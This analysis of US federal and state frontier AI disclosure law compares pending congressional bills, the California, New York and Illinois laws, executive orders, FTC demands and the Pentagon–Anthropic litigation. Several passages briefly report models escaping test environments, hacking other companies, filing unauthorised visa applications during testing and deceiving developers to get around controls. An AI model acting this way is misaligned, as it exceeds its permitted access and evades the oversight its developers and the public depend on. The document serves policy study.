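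The July FRONTIER Act allowed civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, which the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general could enforce. A single violation lasting 30 days would cost at most $30 million. A large developer might pay that to launch on time, so the power to stop a model is probably the stronger deterrent. SAFE's sponsors also promise civil penalties and would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A company whose model broke into another firm's network during a test could owe that firm damages, even if nobody had told the model to attack.

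### Capture by the largest companies

David Sacks's complaint that Anthropic was writing its own regulation gained some support in October, when Politico obtained a draft safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The company confirmed the draft was genuine. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

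These conditions are narrow. Officials could not have blocked a model for giving excellent help with a chemical weapon, or for damage that experts expected to reach $900 million. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Developers could have paid their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent listed risk would have had 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

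Sacks had warned that Anthropic's bill would burden smaller companies, while safety advocates objected that the draft required too little of Anthropic. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release. The June suspension makes that argument plausible, since officials had stopped two Anthropic models without having to meet a test of this kind. Both criticisms could be right, because a law can be cheap for a company with a large compliance staff, expensive for a start-up, and still too weak to stop a dangerous model.

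Supporters of a statute can answer that public scrutiny of lawmaking helped to correct the problem. Politico published the draft on 16 October, and by 20 October Anthropic had said it would revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In November Amodei publicly supported letting states go further than federal law in most areas. However, the correction depended on a leak, because Anthropic had circulated its draft in confidence. Lobbyists can shape a bill for months before the public sees it.

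The bills now before Congress also differ from Anthropic's draft on the points that drew complaints. None overrides stronger state laws, and SAFE uses government testers. The concern about start-ups is harder to settle. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who sponsored the July bill, said it would cover only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance. Whether that stayed true would depend on how often an agency updated the threshold.

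### Delay

Congress may be too slow to help much. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier bills in December, and the bipartisan Senate draft that had seemed days away in September was not among them. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats are due to control Congress from January, which should help the bills, which are mostly theirs, but Trump could veto them.

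Most of SAFE's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if it were signed on 1 January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 two months after it announced Mythos Preview. At that pace, the company could produce nine more generations of models during the 18-month delay.

Supporters have a partial answer in SAFE's emergency power, which the Commerce Secretary would receive almost immediately. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, described it as authority to stop a model that poses a "serious and immediate danger". It would cover the worst cases during the 18 months. But officials can use this power well only if they know that a model is dangerous, and most of the rules meant to get them that information would not yet apply.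 Starting the reporting duties earlier would fix much of this, since a company can report its existing test results long before the government has hired a full team of evaluators.

Congress can sometimes move faster. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay welcoming the July bill, noted that Obernolte and Trahan had gone from a 269-page discussion draft to an introduced bill in seven weeks. But introducing a bill is easier than passing one, and Trahan was already revising this one in November.

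Others worry that a law would help China by delaying the companies. Amodei replies that the United States can slow Chinese developers by other means, chiefly export controls on advanced chips, and that its lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. This argument is more persuasive for a short review than for an open-ended one. MONITOR carries the greatest risk of delay, because under a licensing system the developer must wait for as long as the bureaucracy takes.

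### Rules that go out of date

House Speaker Mike Johnson's point about obsolete legislation has some merit. A law written in 2024 might not have covered the hacking skills that made Mythos Preview a national issue two years later.

The sponsors try to avoid this by leaving the details to others. Under SAFE, CAISI would set and update standards. FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verifiers. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which backed the July bill, argued that "freezing" perfect rules in place would not work and that a competitive market of accountable verifiers could keep up with the technology. But competition could also weaken oversight if developers chose the verifier most likely to pass them.

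Flexibility makes a statute less predictable. Supporters want one partly so that companies can know the rules in advance, but a company reading SAFE could not tell how fast CAISI would later allow its models to improve. The more a law leaves to officials, the more it preserves the discretion that supporters object to now. Congress could limit the problem by setting the procedure in the statute, including deadlines, published reasons and appeals, while letting the agency change technical thresholds. Developers would then know how officials had to reach a decision, even if they could not predict every result.

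### Whether to ban or pause development instead

Some people think disclosure is too weak and that governments should ban or pause the development of more powerful models. A model can do damage before its release. Jacobs said that companies' models had broken out of test environments and hacked other firms, and the advocacy groups' September letter referred to loss of control over unreleased models. A power to block releases would come too late to prevent such accidents, and disclosure may too, if a company learns of a dangerous capability only after the model has used it.

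Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that careful developers can make its risks very small. His argument depends mostly on the last claim, because a delay of a few years would only postpone the benefits, while a loss of control might be permanent. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this claim more than he argues for it, and regards even Anthropic's safety practices as "woefully inadequate".

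The feasibility argument is stronger against a pause by one country than against an international one. An American law could stop American companies but not Chinese ones, so a lasting pause would need an agreement with China and some way to check that both sides kept it. Amodei himself wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety, which suggests he thinks some agreement is possible.

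SAFE would give supporters of a pause part of what they want, because CAISI could test models before internal use and limit how quickly they improve. It would not satisfy anyone who thinks current models are too dangerous to build on. Even a ban would need some form of disclosure, because officials could not tell whether a company had broken it without knowing which companies were training models and how capable those models were.

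## The case for state disclosure laws and the case for a single national standard

The only American laws written specifically to make frontier developers disclose dangerous capabilities are state laws. California, New York and Illinois have passed them, although only California's was in force in early December 2026. Congress could replace all three with a federal law, but people disagree about whether it should and whether states should defer to Congress before it acts.

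One side wants states to keep their laws until Congress passes something at least as strong. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, joined 23 other attorneys general in opposing federal preemption of state AI laws, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). Some conservatives agree. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a report for the Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) treats state policies as evidence of what Americans want.

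President Trump and many technology investors and free-market analysts want one federal standard to replace the state laws. House Republicans Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York complained in a letter that New York's law made the state a "de facto national regulator", S&P Global Market Intelligence reported.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*, but they have differed over how much freedom states should have. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asking the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed a voluntary safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice. Anthropic endorsed California's bill the following month. Dario Amodei's outline for a federal law would let states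 add duties, although Anthropic's earlier draft bill would have overridden some state laws.

### Who the California and New York laws cover

Newsom signed California's law, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed one version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the earlier text with one that follows California's closely, often word for word. The amended *RAISE Act* (New York State Legislature, 2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027.

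Both laws define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the one in the federal bill that David Sacks attacked. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

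A company can work out from these numbers whether the law covers it, which it cannot do with the classified test under Executive Order 14409. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. A developer that found a way to train a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview with less computing power could stay under the threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature.

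Smaller frontier developers also have some duties, such as reporting serious incidents, but both states' laws impose civil penalties only on large developers. A well-funded start-up with a frontier model and little revenue could therefore ignore the reporting rules without risking a fine under either law.

### What the laws count as catastrophic

Developers have to assess and report on "catastrophic risk", which both laws define narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

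- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

If a criminal gang used a model like Mythos Preview to find flaws and write exploits but directed the attack itself, the condition about human oversight would appear to put the attack outside the definition, however much damage it did. The state laws therefore cover help with weapons better than help with hacking, while the June executive order covers only hacking.

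### Frameworks and reports at release

A large developer must publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover, among other things, the company's capability thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it handles risks from using models internally. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

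California lets each developer set its own thresholds but legally requires it to follow its framework, so a company that promises little can comply easily. Even so, the attorney general could sue a company for breaking its own framework, whereas a company that broke the Joint Commitment would face no penalty.

The other public document is a transparency report, which a developer must publish by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information is enough.

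Deployment means making a model available to a third party, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Giving a model to federal testers would therefore not trigger a report, but giving it to companies that use it to secure their own software, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing, probably would. The public can learn about a model it cannot use, but may not learn of it until the day partners receive it, because neither state imposes a waiting period.

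Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Both laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

### Incidents and internal use

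Some reports go only to the state. California's go to its Office of Emergency Services, and New York's to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. In California a developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. Under the amended text from the New York State Legislature, it has 72 hours from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. In both states, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police.

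Few events count as critical safety incidents. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, the theft alone would not count, because unauthorised access qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model that broke out of a test environment and hacked another company would count only in certain cases, such as when someone was hurt or the harm reached the catastrophic scale. The developer would also have to report that the model had deceived it to get around its controls, if this happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and showed materially increased catastrophic risk. These gaps matter because theft and escapes during testing are among the events national security officials would most want to hear about.

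The laws do more about internal deployment. A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, normally every three months. In California the company can choose another reasonable schedule as long as it tells the state, while in New York the office has to agree to the change. A quarterly summary could still arrive too late, because a company moving as fast as Anthropic did from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 could build, use and replace a model between two summaries.

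### Penalties and New York's extra powers

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, while New York's can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company liable to pay it, so the penalties probably deter less than the prospect of a public lawsuit over a safety failure. Neither state's officials can block a release because a model is dangerous.

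California also protects whistleblowers. If an employee who works on safety risks reports a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general or a federal authority, the developer may not punish them for it. New York's act has no such protection, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

New York goes further in other ways. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that lists its owners and contacts, and it must pay a share of the office's costs. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) also lets the office write new rules and consider further reporting and publication requirements, such as information after an incident. Developers' duties could therefore grow without another vote in the legislature.

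### Illinois and the states behind it

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in early July 2026. The act made Illinois the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they are complying with the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
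|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

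CSIS found that earlier versions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act required third-party evaluations, but neither bill still did when it was signed. Illinois kept the requirement but amended it to address concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others about auditors' qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of company secrets, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Legislators also delayed the audit and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens.

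CSIS, whose analysis runs to June, also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Michigan's would require third-party evaluation but was not close to passing.

### What the filings have revealed

The public has learned little from California's first year beyond what companies publish themselves. Incident reports, summaries on internal use and whistleblower reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must produce annual incident reports from 1 January 2027, but these will contain only anonymised, combined information. New York's first report is due a year later. Until then, outsiders have no official count of the incidents companies have reported, and cannot tell whether a low number would mean that little went wrong or that the definition of an incident excluded most problems.

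The published frameworks and system cards are more useful, but leading developers were already writing them. Both legislatures acknowledged this in their findings, but added that not all developers gave consistent and sufficient information. So far, the laws have done more to make it harder for a company to stop publishing or mislead its readers than to bring out new facts.

### State officials and national security information

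State officials can receive sensitive information from developers, and neither law stops them from acting on it. The redaction rules apply to documents that companies publish, so a confidential summary could contain more than the public version. California officials may pass incident reports to the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to national security. New York's office may share its summaries on internal use with other government bodies.

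States are likely to get much less information back from Washington. Neither law requires a federal agency to tell a state what it found when it tested a model, and the NSA's benchmark is classified. Federal agencies can clear selected state officials to see classified information under a programme that President Barack Obama set up in 2010, but the agencies decide what to share. A developer that learned classified results from the NSA could not lawfully repeat them to a state official who lacked clearance.

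Federal officials might also use contracts to keep information from California. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a testing agreement counted as a contract and barred the company from disclosing a finding, the company could argue that the state had no right to it. Officials in California or New York can learn from state disclosures what a company believes about its own model, but these disclosures are a poor substitute for federal testing when assessing the danger requires secret intelligence.

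### How much of a patchwork there is

Supporters of a single standard usually argue that companies cannot sensibly follow 50 sets of rules. States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to figures from the tracking firm Multistate.ai cited by S&P Global. Trump argued that differing state rules were hardest on start-ups.

This argument is weaker for frontier disclosure than for AI law in general. Only three states have passed frontier laws, the thresholds in California and New York exempt most start-ups, and Illinois modelled its act largely on theirs. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as "substantially harmonized" and as having in effect created a national compliance standard. A company can meet both incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours in every state. Compliance would cost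 more if states began to disagree about what to test or which auditors to accept, and New York's rule-making power makes that more likely. California accepts the value of uniformity within its own borders, since SB 53 overrides city and county rules on the same subject.

Critics also object to who is making the rules. *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, by Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, accuses legislators in California, Colorado, Illinois and New York of trying to impose their will on the rest of the country. Frazier also helped propose the voluntary sharing plan that the James Madison Institute endorsed. A developer is unlikely to build one model for New York and another for Texas, so voters in Texas do live partly under rules they had no say in. However, these laws mostly require developers to publish information, and Texans can read a safety framework without bearing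 much of the cost.

Supporters of state laws reply that states can try out ideas before Congress adopts them, and the record gives this some support. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and much stricter California bill. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, a requirement that CSIS found was left out of newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York. The milder approach became law, and Illinois is now adding audits to it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank usually sceptical of regulation, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

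The evidence from these trials is still thin, though. Illinois will have no audits before 2028, and two of the three laws have not taken effect. If Congress preempted them now, it would do so before anyone knew whether they worked.

### The December 2025 order

Trump tried to act against state AI laws without waiting for Congress. His order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge these laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, including any that might force developers to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment. States with listed laws could lose some federal broadband money.

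Section 6 of the order requires the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, to open a proceeding within 90 days of the list's publication. The proceeding must consider whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

The Justice Department set up its task force on 9 January 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reported in June that the Commerce Department had missed its deadline and that the list had still not appeared. That left the FCC waiting, because its own deadline depended on the list.

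The administration's later moves against state laws concerned other subjects. Its July proposal singled out a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" that the state had already repealed (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). In August the Justice Department backed a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Minnesota's ban on software that makes fake nude images (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). In November the department created another task force, this one to coordinate its own enforcement against the misuse of AI (Dille, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, 2026).

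The order did not stop states from legislating either. Illinois passed its law after the order, and Hochul signed the final RAISE Act three and a half months after the order. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion*, which opposes these laws, criticises some states for pairing frontier rules with child safety measures to get around the order. Trump had told his advisers not to propose displacing state laws on child safety.

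### Why an order cannot displace state law

Under the Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, but an executive order is an instruction to the president's own officials. It can override a state law only if Congress or the Constitution has given the president power over the subject. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* notes that the December order does not itself displace, repeal or invalidate any state AI law. Developers in California therefore had the same duties after Trump signed it.

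A federal agency can displace state law by regulation only if Congress has given it the authority. The FCC would have to show that it has this authority over AI models, follow the rulemaking procedure, and defend the rule in court. Its powers come mainly from a 1934 law on communications by wire and radio. A model that writes software is not obviously a form of communication by wire or radio, even if customers reach it over the internet. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation* notes that in 2016 an appeals court overturned the FCC's attempt to displace laws in North Carolina and Tennessee that restricted city-run broadband networks. Broadband is much closer to the FCC's usual work than AI is, so a rule on AI disclosure would be harder to defend.

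An FCC rule would also fit poorly with the administration's preference for voluntary disclosure. To replace state reporting duties with a federal standard, the agency would have to decide what developers must report. If it required almost nothing, states could argue that their laws did not conflict with the standard.

The Justice Department can instead ask a court to strike down a state law as unconstitutional. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts read this as also limiting how far states may burden that commerce. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, argue that many state AI bills risk exceeding this limit because their costs outside the state far outweigh their local benefits. Both work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *National Pork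 Producers Council v. Ross* is an obstacle to their argument. The Court rejected a challenge to California's rules on pork even though most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. Developers that already publish system cards would find it hard to show that SB 53 burdens them more heavily than the pork rules burdened those farmers.

### The March 2026 framework and Congress

Congress could displace the state laws with far less legal doubt. In March 2026 the White House published the legislative recommendations that Trump's order had called for. According to CSIS, the recommendations are short, cover seven themes and propose a light national framework that would override existing and future state AI laws. Hayden reports that the administration defended the proposal by pointing to "woke" laws in Democratic states, including the RAISE Act. That label fits the act poorly, since its text is about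 weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

Congress has not enacted the recommendations. It had already dropped a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill in 2025, and Hayden counted two failed attempts to override state laws by April 2026. Later House and Senate drafts would also have overridden them, but the three main frontier AI bills of December would all leave stronger state laws in force.

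Much depends on whether Congress sets federal disclosure rules before it overrides state laws. The ban on state laws that it dropped in 2025 came with no federal duties, so it would have left developers with no binding rules on disclosing frontier risks. A federal law at least as strict as SB 53 would take little away from Californians and would give people in the 47 states without such laws new rights to information. SB 53 already lets California accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent.

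If Congress displaced state frontier AI laws, states could still act under their more general laws unless Congress limited those too. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their ordinary rules against unfair and deceptive business practices. They accused the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). Such lawsuits can force a company to hand over internal test results, but only after the product is on sale, and only if a court orders it or the company settles.

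## Whether the executive branch can compel disclosure under existing law

Federal officials can already force an AI company to hand over much information, but no federal statute imposes a standing duty on developers to report what their models can do. In September, Merken and Scarcella (2026) explained in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it. The obligation usually depends on another factor, such as a data breach, an effect on investors or harm to consumers.

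Those who think current powers suffice can cite the Defense Production Act, the FTC's subpoenas and the government's bargaining power as a customer. (Export controls, which officials used against Anthropic in June, restrict who may use a model but don't require anyone to report on it.) Supporters of a new statute reply that Congress wrote each of these powers for another purpose, and that none of them covers the information that matters most.

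### The October reporting mandate

On 9 October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force told every AI developer to disclose incidents involving its models immediately and to repair the harm. Anthropic had just told the government that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website. The task force's leaders called the new reporting process "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

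The full text of the task force's October statement cites no statute and sets no penalty. It refers to a memorandum of understanding with the leading companies, apparently the Joint Commitment that Trump had called "morally binding". A week later, NIST, the NSA and CISA published practices for handling the kind of incident the statement covers. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes these practices as voluntary. A developer that ignored the statement would therefore have broken no law that the task force named, and officials would have needed some other power to punish it.

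### The Defense Production Act

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president collect information from companies by regulation or subpoena. The Commerce Department has long used this power to survey industries that the military depends on.

President Joe Biden applied this power to AI on 30 October 2023. His order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Office of the President, 2023), defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious security risk. One of its examples was the automated discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, which closely describes what Mythos Preview can do. The definition was based on a model's underlying ability, so it applied even if the developer had added safeguards.

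Biden told the Commerce Department to make developers of certain AI models report their training plans and the security around them, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. Until the department set its own threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report any very large computing clusters they had.

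In January 2024 the White House announced that it was using the act to compel these reports. BIS proposed a permanent rule that September. The rule would have required a company to notify BIS each quarter if it was training a model above the threshold or planned to within six months, and then to answer BIS's questions within 30 days of receiving them. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and BIS never finished the rule.

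Critics of the reporting duty argued that Biden had stretched the act, which they said Congress passed to secure supplies for national defence, not to let a president supervise a civilian technology in peacetime. Defenders answered that Section 705 plainly covers surveys of industries relevant to defence, and that a model able to attack computer networks is relevant. Their argument is stronger for an occasional survey than for a permanent quarterly duty, which looks more like regulation. No court ruled on the point before Trump revoked the order. A court would now decide it without deferring to the government's reading of the act, because the Supreme Court ended such deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

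Revoking the order removed the instruction to collect reports, but not the power to require them, which only Congress can repeal. Trump could restore the reporting duty with another order if Section 705, which expires unless Congress renews it, is still in force. The new order would not have to contradict Executive Order 14409, which disclaims mandatory licensing but not mandatory reporting.

A revived duty would still have weak points. Before demanding information, officials must make sure that no other agency already has adequate data, so a developer with a CAISI testing agreement might argue that the government knew enough. The maximum penalty for wilful refusal is a $10,000 fine, which is trivial for a frontier developer, or a year in prison, which executives would take seriously. Officials could not use Section 705 to stop a release, however bad the test results. If a company asks for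 confidentiality, officials may not publish what it submits unless the president finds that secrecy would harm national defence, so the act would do little to inform the public.

### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC has more recently used its powers on AI developers. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena that agencies use before deciding whether to sue. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each ran to more than 50 pages and covered documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, and that a spokesperson said individuals at other AI companies had received such demands. Anthropic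 told investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

A company that receives one of these demands may ask the commission to narrow or withdraw it. If the company refuses to comply, the commission can ask a federal court to order compliance. Courts usually do so when the inquiry falls within the commission's authority, the demand is specific enough and the material is relevant.

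The commission's authority is limited to unfair or deceptive practices that harm consumers. If a developer advertises its safeguards as robust while its own tests show that they fail, the commission has a straightforward case. The case is harder if a developer finds that an unreleased model could help design a chemical weapon, tells nobody, and makes no public claim about the model, because no customer has used it or relied on a statement about it. The commission might argue that keeping such a model was unfair, but it would have to show that substantial injury to consumers was likely. Several of the incidents behind the inquiry involved unreleased models, so this gap could matter in the present cases.

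The commission also has a potentially broader power under Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets it order companies to file reports about their business even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. It used this power in January 2024 to study partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, and in September 2025 to study companion chatbots. It could send every frontier developer a similar order about capability tests. But it would have to tie the study to competition or consumer protection, and the study would cover one point in time rather than provide a warning each time a company builds something new.

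Securities law leaves a similar gap. Merken and Scarcella note that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. That rule would not cover a dangerous capability that has not yet caused an incident, and it does not apply to private companies.

Compulsion can also discourage voluntary reports, much as the threat of lawsuits can, because, as Hoefer points out, prosecutors and regulators can also use a candid account. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, so a company that reports an incident to the task force is reporting to the head of an agency that may sue. Officials may have noticed the problem. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, published on the news page of the software vendor Emergent, reported in mid-November that the task force had advised agencies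 to limit liability for 12 months for companies that come forward. If that account is right, the administration began rewarding disclosure within five weeks of threatening companies that stayed silent.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The government can also use its purchasing power to press a company for disclosure. An agency may make disclosure a condition of a contract, and the company can accept or lose the business. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best available evidence of how hard the government can push a supplier that refuses a term, though it concerned how the military could use a model rather than disclosure.

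Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, but Anthropic refused on the 26th.

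Hegseth announced the next day that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor, supplier or partner could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, giving those already using it six months to phase it out, according to Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026). Within hours, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. Hegseth made a formal determination on 3 March, Anthropic received notice by email on 4 March, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from the later court opinion.

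The department relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. One designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets an agency exclude an information technology supplier to protect national security. The agency head must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The act defines supply chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to spy on, disrupt or otherwise manipulate its use. Challenges under the act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the other designation in a federal trial court in San Francisco.

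The act is narrower than Hegseth's announcement. It lets an agency exclude a supplier from its own contracts and from subcontracts for the agency's work, so the Pentagon cannot use it to stop an aircraft maker from using Claude in its payroll department.

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, blocked enforcement of the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic in late March and ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, and had no articulable basis for thinking it would sabotage its own model (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). She called the designation unlawful retaliation that violated both the statute and the company's constitutional rights. The government was expected to fight the ruling.

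On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the other designation, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had ample support for seeing a risk. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation then under way overseas, which left the department unsure that the model would perform when needed. Katsas rejected the retaliation claim because, in his reading, the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. He also found that prompt notice and a later chance to contest the decision satisfied due process. Judge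 Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The judges differed about motive, but much also depends on what "otherwise manipulate" means. Read beside "sabotage" and "maliciously", the phrase suggests a hostile act, such as installing a hidden back door, whereas Anthropic stated its restrictions openly in the contract. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company's 13 October petition for a rehearing argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. CCIA, a technology trade group, made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The department's reply still has some force, because a commander who cannot tell whether a system will work in an operation has a real problem, whatever the supplier's intentions.

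The petition still appeared undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. Morse counted three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings favouring the executive branch.

If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, an agency could plausibly use the same reasoning to demand capability test results. It could call disclosure an essential contract term and say that it could not trust a supplier's product to perform if the supplier refused. A company with other government contracts to protect might comply long before a court heard the case.

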